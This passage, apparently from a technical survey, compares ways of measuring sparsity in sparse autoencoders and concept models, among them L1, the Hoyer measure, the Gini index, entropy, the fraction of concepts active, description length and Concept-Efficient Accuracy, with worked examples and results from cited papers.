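Rescaling the activations helps, but it does not make λ comparable across layers. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They first scaled the activations to a standard average length. In one of these networks, LingBot-VLA, a single λ still gave "very different sparsity" at different layers of the part that generates movements, so they chose λ separately for each layer, aiming for about 80 active concepts.

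Ahmed and colleagues report the L1 weights for another network, π0.5, which they ran on a physical robot with a target of about 50 active concepts. The part that processes images and instructions needed a weight of 2, and the part that generates movements needed 12 or 16, depending on the task. The resulting counts ranged from 30 to 57. To get near the target, they first had to subtract the average activation vector, because an offset shared by every input made up 88 to 95% of each vector's length. Readers therefore learn very little about how sparse a paper's concepts are from its L1 weight alone.

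### The rescaling problem and its two repairs

Unless prevented, the rescaling described in the previous section would ruin training with L1. Halving every concept activation and doubling every direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves L1, and repeating this brings L1 arbitrarily close to zero without making any concept inactive. A ReLU SAE can easily learn to do this, because halving a concept's encoder weights and offset halves its activation.

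Both remedies from that section also work in training. We can fix the length of every direction at 1, or weight each activation by the length of its direction. The weighted penalty is |z₁|‖d₁‖ + … + |z_K|‖d_K‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that the two remedies lead to the same solutions up to scaling. Dividing each direction in a solution of the weighted problem by its length, and multiplying the matching activations by that length, changes neither the reconstruction nor the weighted penalty. Every direction then has length 1, so the weighted penalty equals L1. Dorrell says the weighted version is easier to optimise. Ahmed and colleagues use it and let the lengths vary. L1 measurements for such an SAE should use the same weights, since the plain sum would depend on arbitrary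 lengths.

Even after these repairs, L1 affects which concepts an SAE finds. Suppose one concept stands for text in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and another for digits, which in this dataset occur only inside base64 text. If the two directions are perpendicular and both activations are 1, L1 is 2. A single merged concept for "digits in base64" can produce the same reconstruction with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The penalty therefore favours the merged concept, and the general base64 concept is then inactive on digits. Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no concept is active only when some other concept is. When a larger SAE splits "base64" into narrower concepts, as Bricken and colleagues observed, the cause may therefore be the penalty rather than anything in the network.

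### L1 as a reported score

L1 is much less useful as a measure of the finished result. On the first three inputs of the running example, it is 2.03, 2.00 and 2.02, even though input 1 has one clearly active concept and inputs 2 and 3 have two each.

L1 works in training because it is balanced against the reconstruction error, which gets worse when an activation shrinks. A reported L1 isn't balanced against anything. For example, Bal's refitting test raised the active values of the L1 SAE by 22.5% without activating any new concepts, so L1 went up although there were no more concepts to read.

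Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2015), in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*, likewise argue that L1 is not a measure of sparsity, but that minimising it works when a set of linear equations fixes the scale of the solution. They also claim that this is equivalent to minimising L1 divided by the largest entry, a ratio that does not depend on scale. This equivalence can't hold in general. If the only constraint is z₁ + 2z₂ = 2, the solutions (2, 0) and (0, 1) both minimise this ratio, but only (0, 1) minimises L1.

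One can also fix the scale after training by dividing each list of activations by its Euclidean length. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* does this, so the L1 it reports is the ratio of the L1 norm to the Euclidean norm. The model's training objective has no L1 term. The model sets negative concept scores to zero and, when comparing an image with a text, sums only the n largest products of their concept scores.

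### Measuring how concentrated the activations are

The L2 of a list of activations is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. If m concepts are equally active and the rest are zero, L1/L2 is √m, so (L1/L2)² is an effective number of active concepts.

The **Hoyer measure** puts this ratio on a scale from 0 (all concepts equally active) to 1 (one active concept):

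Hoyer = (√K − L1/L2) / (√K − 1)

**Entropy** starts from each concept's share of the total, pⱼ = |zⱼ|/L1, and is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)

where terms with p = 0 count as zero. H is 0 if one concept has the whole total and ln K if all K concepts have equal shares, so low entropy means high sparsity. The exponential of H is another effective number of concepts. Some authors compute the shares from squared activations.

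The **Gini index** comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income or wealth. Sort the absolute activations from smallest to largest and call them c₁ to c_K. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ/L1) × (K − k + ½)/K

The sum gives small activations a large weight and large activations a small one. If m of the K concepts are equally active and the rest are zero, the Gini index is 1 − m/K, the fraction of concepts that are inactive. The index is therefore 0 when all concepts are equally active and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/K, when only one is active. For the five concepts of the running example, this maximum is 0.8.

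**Top-10 energy coverage** is the share of the total energy (the sum of squared activations) that comes from the ten largest activations. Hurley and Rickard describe sparsity similarly, as a small number of entries containing a large share of the energy. The table below has only five concepts, so top-10 coverage would always be 100%, and we use the share from the single largest activation instead.

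| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.40 |
| L1/L2 | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| Hoyer | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Gini | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Entropy | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Top-1 energy coverage | 99.98% | 90.0% | 59.9% | 100% |

All the measures except L1 rank the inputs in the same order, with input 4 the sparsest and input 3 the least sparse. Unlike a count with a threshold of 0.1, they distinguish input 2 from input 3, because input 2's activations (1.5 and 0.5) are less even than input 3's (0.9 and 1.1). The stray 0.03 on input 1 barely affects them.

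That last result does not hold for large dictionaries, where weak activations can add up. Suppose one concept out of 10,000 has an activation of 2.0 and each of the others has 0.001. The weak activations contribute 10.0 to an L1 of 12.0. The Gini index is 0.17, which suggests a dense description, while the Hoyer measure is 0.95 and top-1 energy coverage is 99.8%. Because of squaring, the weak activations contribute almost nothing to L2 and the energy, but the Gini index does not square activations. If the weak activations are noise, the Gini index needs a threshold as much as L0 does.

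### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

Hurley and Rickard set out six criteria for a good sparsity measure. They took four from the economist Dalton's work on inequality and added two. In the formulas, S is a sparsity score that is higher for sparser lists, c is a list of non-negative numbers, and α is a positive number.

| Criterion | In plain words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Taking from a larger entry and giving to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity | S(…, cᵢ − α, …, cⱼ + α, …) < S(c) if cᵢ > cⱼ and α < (cᵢ − cⱼ)/2 |
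| Scaling | Multiplying all entries by the same number changes nothing | S(αc) = S(c) |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless all entries are equal | S(c + α) < S(c) |
| Cloning | Joining a list to an exact copy of itself changes nothing | S(c, c) = S(c) |
| Bill Gates | Once an entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity | For each i there is a β > 0 such that S(…, cᵢ + β + α, …) > S(…, cᵢ + β, …) for every α |
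| Babies | Adding a zero raises sparsity | S(c, 0) > S(c) |

Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that meets the Robin Hood and Scaling criteria also meets Bill Gates, and that any measure that meets those two and Cloning also meets Babies.

They then tested fifteen measures. Only the Gini index met all six criteria, and the Hoyer measure failed only Cloning. Their results for these two and for the simpler measures are:

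| | Number of zeros | Number of entries at or below a threshold | L1 with a minus sign | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scaling | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Bill Gates | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Babies | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The number of zeros and L1 both fail the Robin Hood criterion. A Robin Hood step turns (0, 1, 3, 5) into (0, 2, 3, 4), but both lists have one zero and add up to 9, so neither measure changes. L1 also fails the Bill Gates criterion. Raising the 5 in the first list to 20 increases L1, which means lower sparsity by that measure, but the criterion requires sparsity to increase.

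The measures in the first two columns count zeros or near-zeros. If we count active concepts instead, adding a zero to the list doesn't change the count, so the measure fails Babies too. L0 as a count of active concepts therefore meets only Scaling, and its thresholded version meets none of the six.

Some of their other results look wrong. They report that L2/L1 fails Rising Tide while the Hoyer measure meets it. But for lists of the same length, the Hoyer measure goes up exactly when L2/L1 does, so either both meet Rising Tide or both fail it. On the paper's own test pair, (1, 3, 5) and (1.5, 3.5, 5.5), L2/L1 falls from 0.66 to 0.64, as Rising Tide requires.

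They also report that Shannon entropy fails all six criteria. Their formula has the wrong sign for a sparsity score, since it rises as the entries become more even. With the sign reversed, the entropy H defined above fails only Cloning and Babies, and ln K − H, which economists call the Theil index, meets all six. The Gini index is thus the only one of the fifteen measures that meets every criterion, but Pastor and colleagues derive a whole family of others that do. One of these is −L1/(√K × L2), which is the Hoyer measure before it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

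The stretching makes the Hoyer measure fail Cloning. The measure gives both (1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) the top score of 1. Cloning requires (1, 0, 1, 0) to score the same as (1, 0), so it would also have to score the same as (1, 0, 0, 0), which is plainly sparser. So no measure can meet all six criteria and also give every list with a single active concept the same score. The Gini index gives (1, 0) a score of 0.5, (1, 0, 0, 0) a score of 0.75 and (1, 0, 1, 0) a score of 0.5.

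For large dictionaries, the Hoyer measure's failure to satisfy Cloning hardly matters. If a dictionary has 16,384 concepts, 50 of them equally active, duplicating every concept lowers the measure only from 0.952 to 0.950. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning "arguable" for some applications, and note that both measures meet all the other criteria when the number of entries is fixed.

### How well the criteria suit concepts

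The criteria describe inequality of wealth, and concepts differ from people in ways that matter here.

The cloning criterion makes sense for wealth, because two identical countries taken together are as unequal as either one alone. But if a dictionary contains every concept twice, the reader has twice as many active concepts to go through and learns nothing more. Zhang and Wang list duplicates as a defect, yet a score that meets this criterion stays the same when every concept is duplicated. The criterion is more reasonable for comparing dictionaries of different sizes, where it amounts to measuring sparsity relative to K.

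Babies is harder to defend, because a measure that satisfies it gives a dictionary a higher sparsity score for containing concepts that are never active. If we add five dead concepts to the running example, input 2's Gini index rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and its Hoyer measure from 0.79 to 0.88, although the description of the input is the same. L1, L1/L2 and entropy do not change.

In a dictionary of realistic size, this dependence on K keeps the Gini index close to its maximum even when the number of active concepts changes a lot. Ahmed and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 concepts and about 50 active. If all 50 were equally active, the Gini index would be 0.997. With 500 equally active concepts, it would still be 0.97. The Hoyer measure distinguishes the two cases better, at 0.95 and 0.83, but the counts of 50 and 500 are easier to understand than either measure.

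The Hoyer and Gini measures don't change when every activation is multiplied by the same factor, which is useful for comparing networks whose activations differ in size. This invariance also means that a faint activation on an otherwise empty input gets a perfect score, as on input 4. The measures can change when only one concept is rescaled. If we double concept 3's activations and halve the length of its direction, input 2 becomes (0, 1.5, 1.0, 0, 0) and its Hoyer measure falls from 0.79 to 0.69, with no change in the reconstruction. Like L1, the Hoyer and Gini measures therefore need directions of equal length, whereas L0 with a threshold of zero does not.

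Rising Tide matters for similarity scores and sigmoid outputs, which often share a baseline. A method that adds 0.2 to every score looks less sparse than one that does not, even if it ranks the concepts identically. Treating it as less sparse may be right if the scores are contributions to a prediction, but not if the baseline is an artefact of how the model computes similarity.

Some measures have the "Bill Gates" property, meaning that they rate a description as sparser when one activation becomes very large. This can hide the number of other active concepts. If one concept has an activation of 50 on nearly every input and thirty informative concepts have activations of about 1, the Hoyer measure scores the description almost as if it contained only one concept. A reader would probably want to ignore the dominant concept and look at the other thirty.

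Whether the Robin Hood property is desirable depends on how the activations are used. Counts suit someone who reads every active concept, because they have two to read on input 2 and would still have two if both activations were 1.0. Concentration measures suit someone who reads only the strongest concept, because that concept makes up a larger share of the total activation when the activations are uneven.

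### Concentration scores in a concept model for text

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) uses most of these measures. Its method reads a small set of concepts from each of several layers of a language model and predicts a label from those concepts alone. A gate between 0 and 1 scales each concept. The gate never reaches exactly 0, so a count of non-zero activations would be of little use. The paper reports the Gini index, entropy and "top-10 mass", which is like top-10 energy coverage but uses absolute activations instead of squares. The two can differ, as on input 2, where the strongest concept has 90% of the energy but 75% of the mass.

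In toxic comment detection, the Gini index was 0.994, and the ten strongest concepts accounted for 96% of the activation mass. The average entropy was 1.64, equivalent to about five equally active concepts, while 22 concepts exceeded a threshold of 0.1. The two counts differ because most of those 22 concepts were weak compared with the strongest few.

In another experiment, a version built on the language model Qwen had to fill in a missing verb. Its Gini index was fairly high, at 0.76, even though 546 of its 768 concepts exceeded 0.1 and the top ten had only 17% of the mass. An index of 0 is a misleading baseline because it requires all activations to be equal. The absolute values of random draws from a bell curve centred on zero have a Gini index of about 0.41, although none of them is zero.

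Top-10 mass and the Gini index can also rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. For classifying emotions in short texts, Ranjbar and colleagues compared their main model, which reads 56 concepts from each of 12 layers, with one that reads concepts from the final layer only. The final-layer model had a higher top-10 mass (0.62 against 0.13) but a lower Gini index (0.66 against 0.75). Ten concepts are a far larger share of a small dictionary than of one with 672, so top-10 mass tends to be higher for the small one.

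Ranjbar and colleagues also used the emotion task to test L1 and entropy as training penalties. The L1 term penalises the average size of the activations, and the entropy term penalises spreading them evenly. The researchers trained the model with all their penalties, with each one left out in turn, and with none. To test how much the model relied on its most important concepts, they set the ten that most supported a label to zero and compared the drop in the label's predicted probability with the drop from removing ten random concepts.

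| Training | Top-10 mass | Gini | Extra fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 0.068 | 0.550 | 0.323 |
| All penalties | 0.130 | 0.741 | 0.287 |
| All except L1 | 0.076 | 0.601 | 0.324 |
| All except entropy | 0.120 | 0.708 | 0.277 |

Removing the L1 penalty reduced concentration much more than removing the entropy penalty, even though L1 measures only size. This is probably because the prediction task keeps useful activations large while the L1 penalty shrinks the rest. The result does not show that L1 is the better penalty in general, because the two penalties had different weights and are on different scales. The penalties had little effect on accuracy, with differences about as large as those between random seeds.

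With all penalties, the ten strongest concepts had almost twice as much of the mass as without any, but removing the ten most supportive concepts changed the prediction slightly less (last column). The ten most supportive concepts are not necessarily the ten with the largest activations, because a concept's support for a label also depends on the weight the classifier gives it.

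## Dividing by the number of concepts

Top-10 mass tends to be higher for small dictionaries, and counts depend on dictionary size too. L0 can never exceed K, the number of concepts, so a larger dictionary leaves room for a larger count. The usual correction is to divide by K:

fraction active = L0 / K

In the running example with ε at 0, L0 is 2.0 and K is 5, so the fraction active is 0.40 and the fraction inactive is 0.60. Interpreto's sparsity ratio also divides by K.

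The fraction active is also the average share of inputs on which a concept is active, whereas L0 is the average number of concepts active per input. In the example, eight of the twenty entries are non-zero, or 40%. The five columns show concepts active on 50%, 50%, 75%, 25% and 0% of the inputs, and these rates also average 40%.

### Reasons to divide

Ten active concepts make up about 83% of a dictionary of 12 but only 0.1% of a dictionary of 10,000. Hurley and Rickard argue that length alone should not make one list of numbers sparser or denser than another. They say a good sparsity measure should approach a fixed value as we draw more values from the same distribution. The fraction of non-zero values does this, but the count of non-zero values keeps growing.

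This argument works well for lists of attributes. CUB is a collection of bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as "striped belly". *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 32 are present on the average photograph. If we deleted half of the attributes at random, about 16 of the remaining 156 would be present. The count would halve even though the birds and their remaining labels were the same, while the fraction would stay at about 10%.

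Dividing by the number of concepts works less well for SAEs, because the concepts that a larger dictionary adds are often rarer or narrower. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows how this affects the best L0 in a toy model with 50 known features, of which 11 are active on average. The first 25 features account for 7.6 of those 11, and SAEs with 25 concepts had the cleanest concepts when their L0 was close to 7.6. The full model's count of 11 would be too high, and its fraction (22%) would give 5.5, which is too low.

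### Duplicated and dead concepts

Suppose an input has m active concepts out of K, and we add a copy of every concept, splitting each activation equally between the original and its copy. The reconstruction stays the same and the count doubles to 2m, but the fraction of concepts that are active remains 2m/(2K) = m/K. In the running example, L0 rises from 2.0 to 4.0 and the fraction active stays at 0.40. Dividing the count by K therefore gives a measure that meets the cloning criterion.

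Suppose instead that we add d dead concepts, which are directions that never activate. The count is still m, but the fraction falls from m/K to m/(K + d), so anyone can make a description look sparser by adding them. Removing the dead concept from the running example raises the fraction active from 0.40 to 2.0/4 = 0.50.

No formula that uses only m and K can avoid both problems. If adding dead concepts never changes the score, the score depends on m alone. If duplicating or triplicating the dictionary doesn't change it either, the score must be the same for m, 2m, 3m and so on. One active concept would then score the same as fifty, so the score couldn't measure sparsity.

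Dead concepts are common enough for this to matter. *ELROND* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, trained SAEs of six sizes on the same 50,000 gradient vectors, with 32 active concepts per vector, and counted the concepts that were active at least once. The table shows three of the six sizes, with the two fractions calculated from the published counts.

| Dictionary size | Concepts ever active | 32 as a share of all concepts | 32 as a share of concepts ever active |
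|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 1.56% | 2.14% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 0.39% | 1.02% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 0.05% | 0.35% |

The fraction of concepts that are active falls by a factor of 32 from the smallest dictionary to the largest, but only by a factor of six among the concepts that the SAE uses at all. Most of the apparent gain in sparsity comes from unused concepts.

The share of concepts that are dead also depends on the training method. Shi and colleagues report that it can reach 90% in a large dictionary if researchers do nothing to prevent it. One method kept it to 7% in an SAE with 16 million concepts, trained on GPT-4's activations. This method initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trains dead concepts to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. With the same L0, a dictionary of that size would have the same fraction of its concepts active whether 1.6 million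 of them worked or nearly 15 million did.

### Dividing by live concepts only

An obvious fix is to divide by the number of live concepts, those active on at least one input. In the running example, this gives 0.50 whether or not we delete concept 5. Duplicating the dictionary doesn't change the result either. The argument above doesn't apply here because this formula uses a third number, the number of live concepts.

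Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and report that each had fewer than 300 active concepts per token on average. If we take 300 as the count for all three, we get these upper limits:

| Dictionary size | Dead concepts | Fraction of all concepts | Fraction of live concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
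| 1,048,576 | 2% | 0.029% | 0.029% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 0.0072% | 0.011% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 0.0009% | 0.0026% |

The choice of denominator makes no difference for the smallest dictionary and nearly a threefold difference for the largest.

However, whether a concept counts as dead depends on how much data we look at. Templeton and colleagues called a concept dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept that is active on one token in 100 million has about a 90% chance of being inactive throughout that sample, yet it could still stand for something real. With a larger sample, we would count more concepts as live, which would lower the fraction even if L0 stayed the same. Fractions from two papers that divide by live concepts are therefore comparable only if the papers used samples of similar size.

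The live fraction can also fall when a description becomes less sparse. Suppose concept 5 in the running example became active on input 4. L0 would rise from 2.0 to 2.25, but the number of live concepts would rise from four to five, so the fraction would fall from 0.50 to 0.45. In a large dictionary, a concept that activates once in a million inputs lowers the fraction almost as much as a dead one does. A higher minimum activity rate would exclude such concepts, but it would add another threshold.

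### Reasons to report the plain count

A person who wants to understand one input only has to read its active concepts, so the size of the dictionary doesn't affect how much they read. If sparsity is supposed to measure the length of an explanation, we should count the concepts in the explanation without dividing by the dictionary size.

The fraction and the number of active concepts can lead to different comparisons when two concept lists have different lengths. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, define sparsity as the fraction of concepts that are inactive and report it for concept bottleneck models on CUB, which has 312 bird concepts, and on SUN, a collection of scene photographs with 102 attributes. One type of model scores 0.966 on CUB and 0.874 on SUN, so the fraction active is almost four times as high on SUN. But 3.4% of 312 concepts is about 11, and 12.6% of 102 is about 13,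 a difference a reader would hardly notice. Another type of model scores 0.837 and 0.557, which corresponds to about 51 active concepts on CUB and 45 on SUN. The bird descriptions are therefore much sparser by fraction, even though they contain slightly more active concepts.

In large dictionaries, the fraction inactive is also as hard to interpret as the Gini index. For Templeton and colleagues, it is at least 99.97% in the smallest dictionary and at least 99.999% in the largest.

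SAE researchers therefore usually compare methods at the same L0. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, did this in a study of whether training twice gives the same concepts. They trained on activations from two image models and two small language models, all with 768 activations per input, and used dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times as large. For each size they aimed for an L0 of about 32, 64 and 128, which makes 36 combinations. The fractions active are:

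| Dictionary size | L0 ≈ 32 | L0 ≈ 64 | L0 ≈ 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1.04% | 2.08% | 4.17% |
| 6,144 | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.08% |
| 12,288 | 0.26% | 0.52% | 1.04% |

Three cells have a fraction of 1.04%, but a reader would have 32 concepts to look at in one and 128 in another. Choi and colleagues compare these two settings for their own method, which replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate search for the best activations on each input. One concept in the smaller dictionary stood for golden retrievers, while six concepts in the larger one had similar directions and responded to more specific things, such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Equal fractions gave descriptions with different levels of detail, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the larger dictionary or the higher count caused the change. Elsewhere in the study, enlarging the dictionary added more concepts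 that reappeared across training runs than raising L0 did.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) varies k and dictionary size separately, using the same three dictionary sizes and k values of 32, 64 and 128. As k rose from 32 to 128, the SAEs' sensitivity to rare features fell by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The averages for the three dictionary sizes differed by only about 1.9 points. For this outcome at least, the number active was a better predictor than the fraction active. If sensitivity depended on the fraction, quadrupling k should have had the same effect as dividing the dictionary size by four.

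Dictionaries with the same L0 can differ in how many of their concepts are usable. Choi and colleagues therefore report a separate "usable atom fraction", the share of concepts that are neither dead nor near-duplicates of another concept. In one experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model, they compared their full method with a version that had parts removed. Out of 12,288 concepts, the stripped-down version had an L0 of 113 and the full version had 110, so the fractions active were almost the same, at 0.92% and 0.90%. But 9,767 concepts in the stripped-down version were dead and 2,144 were near-duplicates, which left only 3% usable. The full version had no dead or near-duplicate concepts.

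Dividing L0 by the number of live concepts would have revealed the problem on Pythia, where it gives 4.5% for the stripped-down version and 0.90% for the full one. It would not have helped on the image model CLIP, where the stripped-down version had 9,270 duplicate concepts but no dead ones. That version's L0 was 116, compared with 130 for the full version, so it looks slightly sparser whether L0 is left as a count, divided by all concepts, or divided by live concepts.

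### Description length

Two dictionaries that each have 50 active concepts per input are equally sparse by count. If one has 1,000 concepts and the other has 16,000, the fraction active is 5% in the first and 0.31% in the second, so the larger dictionary is 16 times sparser by that measure.

A third option is to measure the information needed to specify which concepts are active. There are "K choose L0" ways to pick L0 concepts from a dictionary of K, and identifying one such set takes the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits. This comes to about 282 bits for the smaller dictionary and 484 bits for the larger. Each active concept takes more bits to identify among 16,000 than among 1,000, so the smaller dictionary gives the simpler description by this measure. The first score is therefore a tie, the second favors the larger dictionary, and the third favors the smaller one.

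Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, develop this idea into a way of choosing SAEs. Imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. We send the decoder once, and then the active concepts and their activations for each input. With enough inputs, the cost of the decoder becomes negligible. The description length of one input is then at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ K)

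where B is the number of bits used for each activation and log₂ K is the number of bits needed to name one concept. With B at 7, the two dictionaries above cost about 848 and 1,048 bits. (This formula charges more for naming concepts than the calculation above, because it sends them as an ordered list.) The larger dictionary would have the shorter description if it needed only 40 active concepts where the smaller one needs 50.

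The limit grows with the logarithm of dictionary size, so a larger dictionary raises it only moderately. If we again assume 7 bits per activation and 300 active concepts, the formula gives limits of 8,100, 8,700 and 9,600 bits for the three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues. A 32-fold increase in dictionary size raises the limit by less than a fifth.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use an SAE for GPT-2 to show why the best SAE should be neither too dense nor too sparse. It has 25,000 concepts, with 65 active per token, and takes 1,405 bits. Sending the network's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, we could give every possible 128-token text its own concept, so that exactly one is active at a time. They report 13,993 bits for this, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is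 fewer than sending the activations directly. The SAE still takes the fewest bits of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

The one-concept-per-text dictionary has the best possible L0, apart from a description with no concepts at all, and an extremely low fraction active. Neither score gives any reason to prefer the ordinary SAE. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a dictionary adds a separate concept for a combination of two others. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other, so that both are present on 1%. A dictionary can represent them in two ways:

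| | Concepts | L0 | Fraction active | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | A, B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.94 bits |
| Split | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.95 bits |

Both reconstruct the activations equally well. Splitting always lowers L0, because an input with both A and B has one active concept instead of two. Here it slightly increases the description length, which in this table is the sum of each concept's entropy as an on/off signal. If A and B occurred together on 8% of inputs, the split version would need only 0.69 bits, and the extra concept would be worth having. A new concept can thus shorten the description when the combination is common but lengthen it when the combination is rare.

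The entropy version also handles dead and duplicated concepts sensibly. A concept that never activates has zero entropy, so it adds no bits, while adding an exact copy of every concept doubles the total. Under the simpler formula with log₂ K, dead concepts do add bits. In the running example, removing concept 5 reduces the bits needed to name the active concepts from 4.6 to 4.0 per input under the simpler formula, but leaves the entropy version at 3.6.

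The main objection to description length is that it compares SAEs fairly only when they reconstruct the activations about equally well. An SAE that never activates any concept has a description length of zero bits, because the formula does not include reconstruction error. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore set a maximum error first and compare only SAEs that stay within it. In our example, the larger dictionary might use its extra 200 bits to reconstruct the activations more accurately, but the formula would count only the extra bits and not the improved accuracy.

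Neither L0 nor the fraction active measures reconstruction error, so SAEs should be compared at similar errors. Researchers have to train many SAEs to find several that qualify, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge can take a lot of computation. They also have to decide how precisely to encode each activation. SAEs with the same L0 can still have different errors. Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reconstructed everyday photographs better, but some types of SAE reconstructed bird photographs worse as the dictionary grew.

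Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with about the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had concepts that looked like pen strokes, which many digits can share. Wider and sparser SAEs had concepts that looked like whole digits, and narrower and denser ones had small fragments. The strokes seem the most useful of the three, but this is a judgement from looking at pictures in one simple dataset. Fewer bits also need not mean less effort for a person, since someone who reads the label "striped fur" doesn't have to find it among 16,000 others first.

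### Scores that penalise a long list of concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, someone may have to check the whole list of concepts, so a long list is a cost. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a score that reflects this, called Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA):

CEA = accuracy / (log_k K)^β

K is the total number of concepts, and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could tell all the classes apart. For 200 bird species, k is 8, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 128 classes. The exponent β sets the strength of the penalty, and the paper uses β = 0.25.

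Adding concepts to the list can improve the fraction active while lowering CEA. If a bird classifier with 70% accuracy and 11 active concepts per image goes from 312 to 3,120 concepts and nothing else changes, its fraction active improves from 3.5% to 0.35%, but its CEA falls from 0.54 to 0.50. CEA also doesn't depend on how many concepts are active on an image, so the classifier would get the same score with 300 active concepts as with 11.

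In a comparison of nine methods on eleven datasets, Zhao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 77.3% for DN-CBM, which has 8,192 concepts, and 71.8% for Res-CBM, which has 291 on average. Res-CBM scores higher on CEA, with 56.7 against 53.4 for DN-CBM. The use determines whether 5.5 points of accuracy justify a list 28 times as long, but CEA fixes this trade-off through the value of β, without any evidence from users. There is still a good reason to penalise length. Zhao and colleagues point out that a large enough pool can give high accuracy even if its concepts are random, in which case the accuracy tells us little about whether the concepts make sense.

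### Dictionary size and the quality of concepts

If a lower fraction of active concepts meant better concepts, enlarging a dictionary at a constant L0 would improve them. Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 concepts on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They set k to 32 in all but the JumpReLU SAEs, so the fraction active fell from 25% in the smallest dictionaries to 0.8% in the largest.

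For each human-labelled attribute, they first searched for up to three concepts that together were active on the right images, counting a concept as active whenever its activation was above zero. They measured the agreement with the F1 score. Larger dictionaries score higher on this test even when untrained, because with more concepts to choose from, some will fit by chance. To correct for this, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Any study that looks for the best match in dictionaries of different sizes needs a similar correction.

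A concept can still match a label because of a coincidence in the data, as when a concept for tennis courts matches the label "sports ball". To check for this, they used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example turning a bird's solid breast pattern into a spotted one. They kept 2,933 pairs of original and edited bird images. They also made 2,534 pairs from everyday scenes in the COCO collection by using the generator to remove one type of object.

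The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score (TAPAScore) measures whether the concepts matched to an attribute respond when images are edited to change that attribute. Suppose the images are edited from solid to spotted. If the concepts for "spotted" are active on 10% of the original images and 60% of the edited ones, they rise by 0.5. If the concepts for "solid" fall from 55% to 15%, a drop of 0.4, the score is the sum of the two changes, 0.9. Untrained SAEs score close to zero.

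Larger dictionaries did not always score better. For SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs for the bird photographs, matching and TAPAScore both peaked at moderate sizes in BatchTopK SAEs and in Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Matching peaked at 512 concepts in BatchTopK SAEs and at 256 in Matryoshka SAEs. In TopK SAEs, matching improved up to 2,048 concepts, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger TopK dictionaries thus contained concepts that correlated with an attribute in the photographs but did not respond properly when the attribute changed.

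On the everyday scenes, the TAPAScore of most types of SAE rose until they had about 512 to 1,024 concepts and then fell. JumpReLU's score began to fall only at 4,096, and Matryoshka SAEs did best at 2,048. With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and on birds the largest Matryoshka dictionaries scored highest. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, which fits the overall pattern, but the best size depends on the SAE, the image model and the data.

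Two features of the experiment may make large dictionaries look worse than they are. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, and the rising reconstruction error on birds suggests that some of the larger SAEs overfitted. SAEs for language models train on far more data. The labels are also fixed, so if a large dictionary splits "striped belly" into ten sensible, narrower concepts, three of them will not cover the attribute and the score will fall.

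Among TopK SAEs with 1,024 concepts and k ranging from 8 to 128, those with k of 16 and 32 gave the best balance between matching and TAPAScore. So the number of active concepts can be too high or too low for a given dictionary size, and the dictionary can be too large even when that number is fixed.

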